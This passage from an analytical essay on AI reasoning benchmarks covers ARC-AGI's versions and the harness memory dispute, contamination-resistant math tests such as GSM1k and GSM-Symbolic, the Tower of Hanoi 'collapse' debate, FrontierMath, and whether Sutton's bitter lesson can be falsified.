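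He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its starting knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both learn to win an unfamiliar game nine times out of ten, one after ten rounds of practice and the other after ten thousand. By this definition the first is more intelligent, though a test of their final skill would rate them equal.

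A fair comparison between people and machines also has to control for prior knowledge. ARC relies only on core knowledge, which some psychologists think people have from birth. This includes the ability to count and compare small numbers, and the understanding that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things.

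The original set had 1,000 puzzles. Chollet published 800 and kept 200 private, so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids, with cells in up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer must be right, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

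In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version in a single row of ten cells:

| | Red starts in cell | Blue is in cell | Red ends in cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Example 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Test | 1 | 9 | ? |

After the first example, a solver might think that red moves four cells to the right. In the second, red moves left, which rules this out, but "four cells towards blue" still fits. In the third, red moves only one cell, so it must be moving until it touches blue, and the answer is cell 8. A solver that had stopped at "four cells towards blue" would answer cell 5 and score nothing. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one is little help.

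Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to make real progress on ARC. He was more cautious about what a solution would prove. He called his hopes for the test highly speculative, warned that systems might find unintelligent shortcuts, and admitted nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else.

### Four years near zero, then o3

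GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Simple programs that tried large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. Several generations of models had hardly improved, which was strong evidence of a limit.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles. With 172 times as much inference computation, it scored 87.5%. At list prices for a related model, ARC Prize put the cost at about $27 per puzzle for the first score and $4,560 for the second, while a person would solve one for about $5. The extra computation roughly halved the share of wrong answers, but each doubling of computation raised the score by only about 1.6 percentage points on average.

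OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this, and the test puzzles were different. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

Chollet concluded that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The flat scores before o3 support him, at least for the model sizes anyone had tried. But his claim that o3 proved that "architecture is everything" goes too far. OpenAI had made o3 by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, and Chollet admitted that he could only speculate about how it worked. Someone who had watched the scores stay near zero until mid-2024 could reasonably have concluded that larger pretraining runs would not solve ARC soon, but would have been wrong to conclude that deep learning could not solve it.

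A much smaller model's score is further evidence that GPT-4o's failure was not due to its being too small. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model learned from the public training puzzles and the worked examples in the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles. It was trained on no text and cost less than a dollar to train. GPT-4o scored 5%, but on a different set of puzzles, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

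### ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, and the original set became known as ARC-AGI-1. Chollet had forecast that o3 might score under 30% on the new set even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95%.

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest with a limit of $50 of computation for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to its *Leaderboard*. The team NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, attributes the result to test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters while working on the test, and to heavy use of synthetic data.

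Commercial systems, which were not held to that budget, did better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% by December 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, running inside software from a company called Poetiq, reached 54%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis. Poetiq used an existing model rather than training a new one. Its software gets the model to write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and fixes any errors, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

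ARC Prize's website still carried the slogan "New ideas still needed" after the 2025 contest. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the 85% target and that all the winning systems can run offline, so they did not depend on a commercial chatbot during the test. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden puzzles. In one year the winning entry's failure rate fell from 76% to 9%. New ideas may well have been responsible, but without a definition of a new idea, it is hard to say whether the slogan was right.

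Chen's score shows that a cheap system can solve new puzzles of this type, but it is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. In 2019 he said that a good test should make it impossible to get a high score through unlimited practice, and he tried to choose puzzles that developers could not easily imitate in bulk. NVARC's use of synthetic data suggests that developers found a way to imitate them in bulk. A system cannot memorize the answers to a hidden test, but it can still practise on many similar puzzles.

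Systems with similar accuracy can also differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models with high scores on ARC-AGI-1 can apply the rule they inferred to closely related tasks, since one correct grid does not show that they can.

### Games without instructions

Chollet suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would measure intelligence more directly than fixed puzzles. ARC Prize released one, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March 2026. It has 135 simple games with levels that get harder. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to press buttons, see what happens, guess what counts as winning and carry what it has learned to the next level.

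The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so a model that wastes moves scores lower even if it finishes the level. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI models. The 100% means that people had solved every game, not that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%.

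In April the foundation began comparing players with the median person on each level instead of the second-best, which raised scores slightly for both people and models. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old method, one lucky run could set the standard. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%.

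Over the following months scores rose sharply:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | 0.26% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

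The two columns differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize uses its standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. This harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

ARC Prize began reporting adapter scores after a complaint from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026, that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% had puzzled its researchers, since the same model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They found that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

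Suppose the model works out on its fifth move that touching a yellow square opens a door. On its sixth, it can still see which buttons it pressed and a brief note about each, but no longer its reasoning. It may therefore have to work out the rule again, which is a severe handicap in a test of learning.

OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

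Five weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the next model on hidden games. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. It wrote each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. With the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer moves.

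### How the dismissals fared

People who expected these failures to pass could discount them in several ways. They could say, for example, that a model might reason well but have trouble seeing the pattern, because a grid that a person takes in at a glance reaches a language model as a long string of symbols. OpenAI considered a similar explanation when it asked whether two-dimensional games were unusually hard for its models. Its experiment suggests that this was not the main problem with ARC-AGI-3, because Sol received the games as text under both harnesses and better memory nearly tripled its score.

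The visual explanation may be better for ARC-AGI-1, since o3's long reasoning could have helped it read the grids as well as find the rules. But a quirk that lasted from GPT-3 to GPT-4o was still a real failure, and calling it a quirk would not have helped anyone predict when it would end.

The complaint about the harness has held up much better. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and its post recommends its own software settings, but ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways and found a 36-point gap at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Argon later showed a gap of nearly 48 points. Faisal also reports that the contest's best-paper prize went to Alexis Fox and colleagues, who let a model use code to search a complete history of its game. These results suggest that memory was holding the models back.

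In earlier successes at games such as Go and Dota, researchers had built a lot of human knowledge into the software around the model. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), ARC Prize kept its harness simple, without this hand-made support, to see whether models could work out a strategy by themselves. The adapter is compatible with that aim because it contains no information about the games and only lets a model remember its own thoughts, as people taking the test could.

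The harness was unfair to Sol in July, but it explains only part of the early failure. With its memory restored, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier games, about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Between July and September, the score with ARC Prize's own harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Unless the foundation had greatly improved that harness in the meantime, most of the rise came from a better model.

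The remaining dismissal is that the puzzles have little to do with useful work. Enthusiasts may express this view by ignoring the results. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay from July, called the score of 7.8% "scandalous" and complained that the industry's admirers usually don't notice such results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a scholarly version of the objection, warning that a definition of intelligence tied to ARC may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

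This objection was right that a low score can be a poor guide to what else a model can do. Sol did terribly at ARC-AGI-3 but could solve an open problem in mathematics. A high score can also mislead. Vakde's little transformer scored many times higher than GPT-4o on ARC but could not have answered a simple question in English. Chollet had proposed studying, once good solvers existed, how well ARC scores predict real-world usefulness. That study would now be feasible and more informative than further argument.

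But the ability that ARC was meant to measure did matter. The reasoning models that scored well on ARC-AGI-1 also made large gains in mathematics and science. ARC Prize also says that its tests predicted and tracked the arrival of reasoning models and coding agents. It is fair to say they tracked reasoning models, since the score jumped when those models appeared, but the claim of prediction is harder to defend because a low score shows that something is missing without showing when or how anyone will supply it.

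Insiders also used the test when it suited them. In December 2024, Sam Altman and Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, presented o3's score with ARC Prize at a launch event. To its credit, when its models did badly in 2026, OpenAI looked for a specific fault, measured its effect and published numbers that others could check, rather than calling the test irrelevant.

Some sceptics were less careful. A reader commenting on the Algorithmic Bridge essay wrote that even a score of 100% would "still be irrelevant", because companies would get it by training on large numbers of similar games. Some of the improvement may have come from such training, which would make a high score less impressive by Chollet's definition. But the reader, like Sotala, had decided what a pass would mean before seeing one. Someone could test the suspicion by giving the models a new type of game that no developer had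 been able to imitate.

### A new version each time

Whenever models approach the top score on one version of the ARC puzzles, the ARC Prize foundation produces another on which they do badly. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and TBPN Digest mentions plans for a new version each year, up to a fifth.

The charge that ARC's makers keep moving the goalposts is mostly unfair. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he intended to add puzzles, and ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022, long before o3. He said repeatedly that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to AGI. He said we would know AGI was here when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this test, a new version is legitimate as long as people find it easy. His forecast that ARC-AGI-2 would be hard for o3 also looks sound, because the best commercial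 model a year later scored only 37.6% without extra software.

The method does affect how we should read the scores, though. ARC Prize describes the aim of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. Designers who look for whatever models still cannot do will find a near-zero score at launch almost by construction, as with the adversarial question sets that Bowman criticised. The launch score of 0.26% therefore proves that a gap existed, but does not show how much of human ability lay inside it. The time each version lasts is more informative:

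| Version | Released | High score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5% in December 2024 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 91.25% in December 2026 | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9% in September 2026 | 5 |

These intervals were measured under somewhat different conditions. Chen's system had to work within the contest's budget, o3 used an enormous amount of computation, and Astra had the adapter. Early versions of ARC also attracted far less attention, so more developers were trying by 2026. Even so, ARC's makers are finding it harder to produce a test that lasts, which by Chollet's own criterion is a sign of progress towards AGI.

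That progress is in tension with another of his claims. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes his claim that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. He might still be right, since nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without that shift. But OpenAI's language models produced the first high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, and he has not said what result would show that he was wrong.

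ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to measure an "invention gap", using tasks that require genuinely new ideas. It will be consistent with the criterion Chollet set out in 2024 if ordinary people can do those tasks easily. But if most people would fail them too, a low score for AI would no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have.

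## Altered and newly written tests of reasoning

ARC's makers kept their test puzzles private so that no model could recall the answers. Researchers who study mathematical reasoning have instead altered published problems, by changing names or numbers or adding an irrelevant detail, or written new problems after the model's training. Both are memorization-resistant benchmarks. When a model does worse on one than on the published original, people often conclude that it had memorized the original, but the lower score can have other causes.

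### New problems in an old style

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models were getting over 90% of its test questions right. To find out how much of this was memory, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 similar problems without help from AI. In one of these, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so at what price should he sell? (The answer is $44.)

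The new set, GSM1k, resembles the old one in the number of steps its problems take and the size of their answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
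| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

A little algebra helps in reading these gaps. Suppose a model can work out a share $a$ of such problems, and has also memorized the answers to a share $m$ of the published ones, whether or not it could have solved them. It will score $a$ on new problems and $a + m(1-a)$ on published ones, so

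$$\text{gap} = m(1-a)$$

Phi-2 solved about half of the new problems, scoring about six points lower than on the original ones. Even if memorization caused the whole gap, Phi-2 had memorized only about one answer in eight. It had no answers to recall for the new problems it did solve, so it was not just reciting. If GPT-4o had memorized the same share, its gap would have been less than one point, because it could already solve nearly all the problems without memorized answers. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a strong model's training data were clean.

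Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view for a different reason. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and they doubted that Mistral had removed test questions only from its largest model's training data.

They also found that models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests some memorization. But Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps although it gave the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models had almost no gap although they had seen a few of the questions in training. A developer can also produce a gap by training on problems in the same style, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026), a proposal for detecting contamination, adds that the new problems might be harder than GSM8K's in some way that nobody matched. Changing the worked examples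 in the prompt also shrank Llama 3 8B's gap from 6.2 points to 2.3.

Some newer models still have gaps. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2 to 7% for SDAR-Chat, a family of small open models. But GSM1k is becoming less useful for measuring them, because its makers promised to publish it by June 2025 and later models may have trained on it. The leading models also had little room left to improve on it.

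### Changed numbers and small kiwis

Researchers at Apple altered existing problems instead. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers to make 5,000 problems. They tested 25 models. In further versions, they added either one or two conditions that affected the answer or an irrelevant detail.

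In one problem with an irrelevant detail added, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant detail |
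|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. The second column of scores supports this only weakly. Their statistical test treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of more than six points. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under another test that allows for this error.

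Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompts. They also found that the altered problems contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Apple's researchers had said. Adjusting for this removed about half of the remaining significant results. A model that makes more mistakes with larger numbers is weak at arithmetic, which is different from having memorized the question.

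That correction has spread slowly. Six months later, in November 2026, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still cited the drop as a sign of memorization.

GPT-4o's score fell by over 30 points when the questions included irrelevant details, far too much to be explained by chance or larger numbers. It had solved almost all the same templates with new numbers, so memorized answers can't have been the main problem. It apparently tried to use every number in a question, which makes sense for school problems because they rarely contain useless numbers, but works poorly elsewhere. Some of the added details also make this mistake easy to make. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well wonder why the donation was mentioned.

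Still, most of the models did poorly after being shown eight worked solutions to the same question with other numbers and no irrelevant detail. o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, had the best score, 77.4%. Długosz and colleagues left out both the irrelevant details and OpenAI's models, so their corrections do not apply to this result. This part of the study is the most worth repeating on the models of 2026.

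### Four puzzles and a collapse

Much of the same Apple group then tested reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that these models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. This suggested that the models' training data included the older questions. The researchers therefore used puzzles, which they could enlarge one piece at a time.

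| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ discs to another peg, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one gap | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is present | 11 for three pairs |
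| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks into a given order | Depends on the order |

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to list every move. They did well on small versions of each puzzle, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left in their budget. Giving them the algorithm for the puzzle hardly helped. The researchers concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

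*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a rebuttal that Claude mostly wrote and Lawsen meant as a joke, raised three objections worth taking seriously. First, each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 13 discs would need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that most of the models could write. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so the experimenters had marked models wrong on puzzles that can't be solved. Third, when Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

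In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the river crossings with six or more pairs, but stood by the rest. With eight discs, models typically made their first wrong move at about the 40th of 255, long before they could run out of space. Most models also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. The researchers refused to accept programs as answers because they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

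Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) corrected the faults and repeated the test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro only river crossings that have a solution. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, and also solved the puzzle for two and three pairs in a two-person boat. It still struggled with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, probably because so few sequences of moves work. The collapse at three pairs in the original paper was therefore specific to the models tested there, not a limit of reasoning models in general.

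The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, to keep each answer short. Gemini still began to fail at around eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that no model ran out of tokens in its own Hanoi test, and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

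But does the collapse show that reasoning broke down? Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a duller explanation, in which small errors in a model's attention build up over a long, repetitive task until one of them changes the output. In a simple case of their formula, the accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ is

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ measures how noisy the model is. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. If we take $c$ to be that number, a model that solves six discs 95% of the time will solve seven about 52% of the time, eight 17% and nine 4%. On a graph with discs along the bottom, that looks like a cliff, though nothing special happens at seven discs.

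The full formula fitted most of the results from three models on eight kinds of task, but failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, so he has some stake in the gentler explanation. But that explanation also fits *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (late 2025), which describes a system built around language models that completed over a million steps without a mistake, enough for 20 discs. The system could not have worked if the individual steps had been beyond the models.

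So the reasoning models of mid-2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred moves by themselves, which matters to anyone who wants a long procedure followed exactly. But the results do not establish a fundamental barrier. A few months later, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 additions in a single turn, which suggests that the limit on such work was already rising.

### Olympiad proofs and research problems

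Each year's mathematics competitions supply new problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, one of the hardest American contests for school students. Earlier evaluations had mostly checked final answers, but this one required complete proofs. Most of the models scored under about 5%. Evidently, models that did impressively on final-answer competitions could reach a right answer without being able to justify it.

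Four months later Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025). Those problems were new as well, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The contest was different and the model was specially prepared, so the two scores don't measure the improvement of any one system. But the Gemini result does show that language models could write olympiad proofs.

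Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original, mostly unpublished problems that go well beyond school mathematics. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began as 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. Epoch AI said some of these problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

| Date | System | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% |
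| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The last score is on a revised version of the tier. QbitAI reported the score in September 2026 and said that Astra had solved the one problem no AI had solved before. As recently as September 2025, GPT-5 had the best overall score on FrontierMath, at 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

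Sceptics had a specific reason to distrust OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, recounts that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. Keeping the test from the public therefore gave little protection against OpenAI. A verbal agreement did bar the company from training on the problems, and Epoch AI kept 50 of them back for independent tests.

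*AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems in the May 2026 test, with no limit on how much computation it used. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves and the system's developers never saw them, so access to the answers can't explain the whole rise from 5%. But FrontierMath checks only final answers, so it could miss the weakness that *Proof or Bluff?* exposed.

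### Naming a fault or saying "wait"

People who dismissed these failures did so in two ways. Some named a fault in the test that others could check:

| Test | Alleged fault | What checking showed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | The drops could be chance | True for 12 of 20 open models |
| GSM-Symbolic | The altered problems had larger numbers | True, and it explained about half of the remaining cases |
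| River Crossing | Some cases had no solution | True, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved very large cases that did |
| Tower of Hanoi | The answers were too long to write | True above 12 discs, but models failed at eight |
| Tower of Hanoi | Models should write a program instead | They could, but this tests a different ability |

All of these objections had some merit, as did OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness, but none made a whole study worthless. They immediately helped readers identify which results to stop relying on, and Apple's researchers withdrew some of their own data in response.

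Other people said only that a later model would do better. On mathematics they were right, after four months for olympiad proofs and 14 months for Tier 4. Criticizing the tests would have been a poor response there, because the failures were real. The models of March 2025 could not write the olympiad proofs, regardless of any flaws in the marking.

But "wait" gives no reason to expect success on one problem more than another. Someone could have said it about GPT-4o and the kiwis, or in 2013 about pictures altered to fool image classifiers, a problem that still has no full solution. Mathematics had features that made rapid progress more likely, most importantly that computers can often check the answers, so developers can reward correct ones in training. Someone who had pointed to those features in March 2025 and named a date would have made a much better argument than someone who just expected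 the next model to fix the problem.

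## Whether the bitter lesson can be tested

People who expect the next model to succeed often appeal to the "bitter lesson", a claim about the history of AI that Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made in 2019. If true, it gives them a reason to discount many failure reports at once. How good that reason is depends on what Sutton claimed and on whether any result could show he was wrong.

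### What Sutton claimed

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had ultimately proved far more effective than methods built on human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if they will always have today's computers, so they try to improve their results by building in what they know about the problem. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it become more effective.

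He described four steps. Researchers build their knowledge into a system. This always helps at first, and they find it satisfying. Later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. Finally, someone makes a breakthrough with the opposite approach, which is to scale up learning or search (trying out large numbers of possibilities).

| Field | Knowledge that researchers built in | What did better |
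|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Features of the game that reduced the need for search | Search and learning from self-play, 20 years later |
| Speech | Words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
| Vision | Edges, cylinders and other hand-chosen features | Deep networks |

Sutton did not mention language models. He also did not claim that size alone would be enough, since he wrote that computation helped once "a means was found to put it to good use". He set no deadline for a general method to win, and he did not say that today's leading method will stay ahead.

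Anna Rogers, in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading of Sutton's bitter lesson essay from a "hard" one. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need. Sutton's examples support only the soft reading, but a proponent who dismisses a failure because the next model will be bigger has to assume something close to the hard one.

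### Chess knowledge and stop signs

Even the soft reading fits some of the cases imperfectly. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the chess computer that won in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many from expert knowledge of chess. One rule concerned rooks stuck behind a pawn that might soon capture another pawn. Deep Blue's builders said this rule was critical in the second game of the match.

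Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid. AlphaZero, which learned chess two decades later from the rules alone, is a much better example of Sutton's point. But Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. If so, Sutton could be right about which approach wins "ultimately" and still be a poor guide to the next five or ten years.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He mainly objected that the winning methods had moved the human work elsewhere rather than removing it. Networks that recognise images owe much of their success to engineers who built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need far more computation. Engineers also choose the network's design and how to train it, and people label the examples.

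Brooks gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he said, because they know that stop signs are red. Engineers could build in the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting, or they could collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn it. Brooks counted both as adding human knowledge.

His other objections concerned the resources that networks require. People can learn from a handful of examples, while networks may need billions, and only very large companies can pay for the training. Chips were improving more slowly, which threatens the growth in computing power that Sutton said caused the whole pattern. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20, and chips designed to save power work only for particular kinds of network. Brooks thought the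 better lesson was to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

Sutton has since given what amounts to an answer in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", but that they should improve with more computation and not depend on more human input. This deals well with Brooks's point about network design, because engineers design an image network once and it keeps improving with more data and computation, whereas a hand-written edge detector does not. It deals less well with the labels, because people have to supply new ones for every new task.

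In the same interview, Sutton's colleague Khurram Javed made an argument much like Brooks's. He objected to synthetic data, training examples that a program generates, because human experts must decide which examples are good. When the interviewer replied that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators. So a fair test of the lesson would need to count the human work on both sides.

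### What could refute the scaling hypotheses

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule something out. "All metals expand when heated" does, because a single metal that shrank would refute it. But no number of expanding metals can refute "Some metal shrinks when heated," since the next one tested might shrink. Likewise, no model's failure can refute "A larger model will eventually do this," since a still larger one might succeed.

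Rushing and Gomez-Lavin apply Popper's standard of falsifiability to scaling. The weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law, meets the standard because it would be false if developers kept adding computation and the loss stopped falling. They also state that the exponent lies between 0.1 and 0.35, which is specific enough to be proved wrong. Read literally, that range is already wrong for language, where Kaplan and McCandlish's group measured about 0.05. Nobody abandoned scaling as a result, since believers care about the steady fall in loss and not the exact exponent.

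Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak hypothesis uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only if lower loss brings new abilities. The strong hypothesis is that lower loss does bring new abilities, and that they appear suddenly and unpredictably. It is not tied to any particular ability, model size or date, so they conclude that it cannot be refuted in its present form. They want researchers to register their experiments in advance and to state, before training, which abilities they expect.

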